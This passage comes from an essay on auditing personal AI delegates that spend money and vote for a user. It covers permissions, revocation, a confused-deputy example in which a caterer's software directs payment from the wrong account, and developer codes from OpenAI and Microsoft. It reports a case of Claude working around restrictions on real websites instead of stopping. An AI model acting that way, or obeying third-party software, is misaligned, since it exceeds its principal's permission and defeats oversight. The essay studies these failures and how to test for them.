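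A harder test is to give the delegate a task it can finish only by exceeding its permission, and check that it stops. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping. A designer therefore shouldn't treat giving the delegate a task as permission to do whatever would complete it.

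*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, gives the example of someone who wants an agent to prevent late fees. The agent needs access to move money to pay bills, but the same access would let it put the money into a risky investment. A narrower permission would name the companies it may pay and the most it may pay each. However, someone has to set that up, and if the permission to pay the rent expires unnoticed, it will cause a late fee.

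A delegate that logs in with Mara's password has no separate permission to revoke. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation and compare it to giving a friend your entry code for a nightclub. You can't shut the friend out without changing your own code, and the club can't tell which of you came in. A tester can revoke the delegate's access and then check that Mara can still log in and that the shop's records show which of them placed each past order.

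It is harder to judge whether the delegate asks at the right times, because the decision to ask depends on values that nobody can observe. But an auditor can check whether its questions vary in the right direction by giving it equally uncertain requests for an €8 bag of coffee, an €80 refundable ticket and an €800 nonrefundable one. The delegate should ask more often as the stakes rise and less often as the order history becomes clearer. Asking also causes delay, and a cheap fare may be gone by the time she replies.

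To test tasks that pass through several agents, the auditor can rerun Mara's €200 birthday dinner, add up the spending limits given to the caterer's and decorator's agents, and time how long each agent takes to stop after she cancels.

The auditor should also try an old attack that security engineers call the confused deputy. For example, a user who lacks permission to write to a billing log names it as the output file for a program that has permission, and the program overwrites the log. Similarly, the caterer's software might name Mara's savings account as the one to charge for the deposit, and her delegate might pay because it has access. Giving the delegate permission to pay €60 from the dinner budget, rather than a general permission to make payments, would prevent this. However, some services accept only a full login, so a delegate with such narrow permissions can't use them.

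Reporting votes by model lets an auditor work out how many errors would change a result. Suppose a cooperative with 40 members approves a bicycle shed by 22 votes to 18, and delegates running on one model cast 20 of the votes. If that model turned two "no" votes into "yes" votes, the members were actually split 20 to 20. A report by account would show only 40 accounts with one vote each. Members would have to disclose which model they use, and some won't know.

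### One late-night order and one vote

Mara lets her delegate order one dinner each weeknight, for up to €15, until the end of March. She also lets it vote on repairs that cost her household up to €50. At eleven on Thursday night she writes "get me some dinner". Her cooperative is also voting on a new boiler, which would cost each household €2,400. The poll closes on Sunday.

| Constraint | Thursday's dinner | The boiler vote |
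|---|---|---|
| Rankings that hold or that she confirmed | Soup comes last at every hour, but salad and pizza are unranked | None, because she has never voted on heating |
| Inferences she can correct | "Pizza after ten, never soup" | "Tends to oppose large bills", based on three votes |
| Its own influence | It leaves out 14 orders for which it had preselected pizza | It leaves out two votes she cast after reading its advice |
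| Stated goals before inferred traits | Her only stated goal is dinner | Her savings are no reason to vote "yes" |
| Permission | Covers the order | Doesn't cover the vote |
| Value of asking | She is holding her phone, so a question costs little | High, and there are several days to answer |
| Passing it on | The restaurant's agent gets the dish and the address | She hasn't allowed it to pass on her vote |
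| Weight by model | Doesn't apply | The platform lists any vote it casts under its model |
| Result | Asks, then orders | Asks, and abstains if she doesn't reply |

On Thursday the delegate asks "Salad or pizza?" and buys whichever she picks. It records her answer as one more choice made at night, which doesn't show what she prefers in general. If she falls asleep without replying, it orders nothing.

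If the delegate ordered the pizza without asking, it would favor what Mara wants at night over what she wants in the morning, every night, without her having decided that it should. Asking may still seem fussy, since the delegate has permission, it is nearly certain that she will say pizza, a wrong dinner does little harm, and not asking would save her a message. But she can end the questions by telling it once that pizza is fine at night, or that she wants nothing heavier than a salad after ten. It can then order without asking.

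The delegate writes to her about the boiler vote on Monday, giving the arguments on both sides in random order and no recommendation. If she answers "yes", it votes "yes", because her answer supplies both the preference and the permission for this one vote. If she hasn't replied by Sunday, it abstains. Some cooperatives require a "yes" from a majority of all members, so abstaining there has the effect of a "no", and the delegate should mention that in Monday's message.

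An auditor can then change one fact at a time. If the dinner permission expired last week, the delegate should ask her to renew it before ordering. If the boiler costs only €40, the vote falls within her permission, but the delegate should still ask because it has no ranking to act on. If Mara inherits a fortune, the delegate's behavior should not change.

### Where the constraints conflict

Most of these rules produce more messages. Bucci and colleagues describe how a cautious user can begin by granting an agent very little and considering each request, then start clicking "OK" without thinking, and finally, to stop the interruptions, grant it broad permission. They call the first stage of this decline "May I?" fatigue, and the gradual loosening authority creep. Expiry dates make it worse, because twelve permissions that lapse every three months need 48 renewals a year, or almost one a week.

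The delegate should therefore ask about rules more often than about single cases. "Is pizza always fine after ten?" can replace many questions about single orders. Permissions for cheap, reversible purchases can last a year, and unused ones can lapse without a reminder. Mara could also limit how many questions the delegate asks each week. Once it reaches the limit, anything that still needs an answer should wait, because a delegate that acted whenever it ran out of questions could gain authority by asking trivial ones early in the week. An auditor can check for authority creep by listing the permissions Mara has added since the first month and asking her which ones she remembers granting.

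People also act in ways that seem to contradict their stated rules. Suppose Mara has set her salad rule and then, at five past eleven, writes "pizza tonight". The delegate should order the pizza, because this is a specific instruction about tonight. It should keep the rule for tomorrow, since one exception doesn't withdraw it. But if she asked in advance for a lock that delays any change to the rule until the next morning, the delegate should decline to order the pizza, though she can still order it herself. The delegate may decline because it doesn't need authorization to do nothing.

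The delegate should report exceptions, however many accumulate, and leave the rule in place until she changes it. This will sometimes keep a bad rule in force for months, but that seems less harmful than letting the delegate decide which of her instructions she meant.

Auditing requires records that someone else could misuse. A log good enough to test Mara's delegate contains every menu she saw, what tempted her and which messages the delegate read before acting. Testing the delegate on invented people reduces the problem, because an auditor can run most of the tests without opening a real log. The parts of Mara's log that the auditor doesn't need can stay on her device, and she can delete the details of a permission some time after it expires.

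A chain of agents doesn't need to expose everyone in it either. In the scheme Bucci and colleagues describe, each person or agent has to know only whom they delegated to. If something goes wrong four steps down, Mara holds the first agent's provider responsible, that provider holds the next one responsible, and so on. She would still want to see what kind of agent handled each step and what information it received, but she doesn't need the name of the decorator's bookkeeper. The weakness is that she depends on each provider to pursue the next.

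Voting reports raise the same issue in small groups. If only one member of the cooperative uses a particular model, publishing how that model's users voted reveals her vote. The platform could publish the number of votes per model and let an auditor confidentially examine how each group voted.

Limits on voting weight conflict with people's freedom to choose a delegate. If 28 of 40 members use the same model because it is the best one, capping its share would force some of them to accept a worse representative. Members could evade the cap anyway by casting their own votes as the model advised. Bucci and colleagues similarly argue that forbidding people to re-delegate access rights makes systems less secure, because people share their passwords instead, and then the log no longer shows who did what. They describe an experimental system that warned users when a delegation broke company policy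 and let them explain why they needed it.

A voting platform could warn its members in a similar way and check the result when one model might have decided it. Suppose a proposal passes by 5,200 votes to 4,800, with 4,000 votes cast through one model. If that model had turned 200 "no" votes into "yes" votes, or 5% of the votes it cast, the correct count would be tied and the proposal would not have passed. Asking 200 of the model's users at random how they had wanted to vote would then reveal about ten such errors, give or take six. That would be enough to justify asking the rest of them before the decision takes effect. Members could still use whichever model they prefer.

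### What developers have published

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. A model could easily misread this as allowing it to infer permission, but the new text guards against that, as Mowshowitz (2026) shows by quoting it at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. GPT may point out that a user might regret an angry email, but it must not treat its forecast of what the user will eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made". This is very close to the rule that Mara's delegate needs permission and not just a good prediction.

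Other parts of the Spec also fit the constraints. GPT should check with people when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection, and it should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask GPT to argue from a particular perspective, but it should not infer that wish from what it thinks they would like to hear.

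The Spec differs on memory. According to Mowshowitz's summary, GPT should use what it knows about a person's history without overgeneralizing or overriding the details of a request, and should do so silently or naturally where possible. Silent use suits conversation better than it suits a delegate that spends money, because Mara can't correct an inference she never sees. OpenAI also moved its rule about controlling side effects to a level that users can override. Letting Mara override it is reasonable when the side effects fall on her, but less so when they fall on her neighbors.

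Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. An audit has a similar flaw if every test has one clearly correct response, because a delegate may pass them all and still mishandle a hard case, such as a request for pizza that contradicts a standing rule about salad.

Microsoft's draft code for its own models focuses more on control. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and is meant to guide development from 2027. According to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), a model that works on its own has an agreed stopping condition and needs renewed authorization to continue past it. Web pages, files and other AI systems have no authority over the model by default, so it would treat a message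 from the caterer's software as information, not an instruction. The model should also fail at a task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) adds that a model may not expand its own goals and that any agents it delegates to must work under limits at least as strict.

These rules would help considerably with expiry, revocation and delegation chains. The draft's order of authority is more awkward for a personal delegate. It puts Microsoft's code first, the policies of the business that deploys the model second, and the user's preferences third. If a supermarket supplied Mara's delegate, the supermarket's policies would outrank her wishes. A principal should therefore know which business deploys her delegate, and an auditor should test requests where that business's interests differ from hers, such as a request for a cheaper brand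 of coffee from another shop.

Bucci and colleagues approach the problem through access control and don't rely much on the model to restrain itself. Their draft lists seven features of sharing that people rely on offline. For example, a person can pass on part of a permission, the recipient can pass it on again, anyone who granted a permission can withdraw it, and someone is responsible for each grant. They also propose a policy enforcer, an ordinary program without AI that holds all the passwords and blocks requests that break the rules. It can reliably stop Mara's delegate from spending €16 but can't determine whether she wanted the pizza.

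The risk of shared passwords also gives Mara a reason to approve the usual kinds of helper when she sets up the delegate. If the delegate had to ask for approval before every restaurant booking, someone would soon give it her login.

None of these documents proves how a particular delegate behaves. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. When Microsoft published its draft, it was not using the draft in training. Hennis points out that the code covers Microsoft's own models but not the others it hosts, so two features of the same product could follow different rules. An auditor needs to know which model runs Mara's delegate and has to repeat the tests whenever the provider replaces that model.
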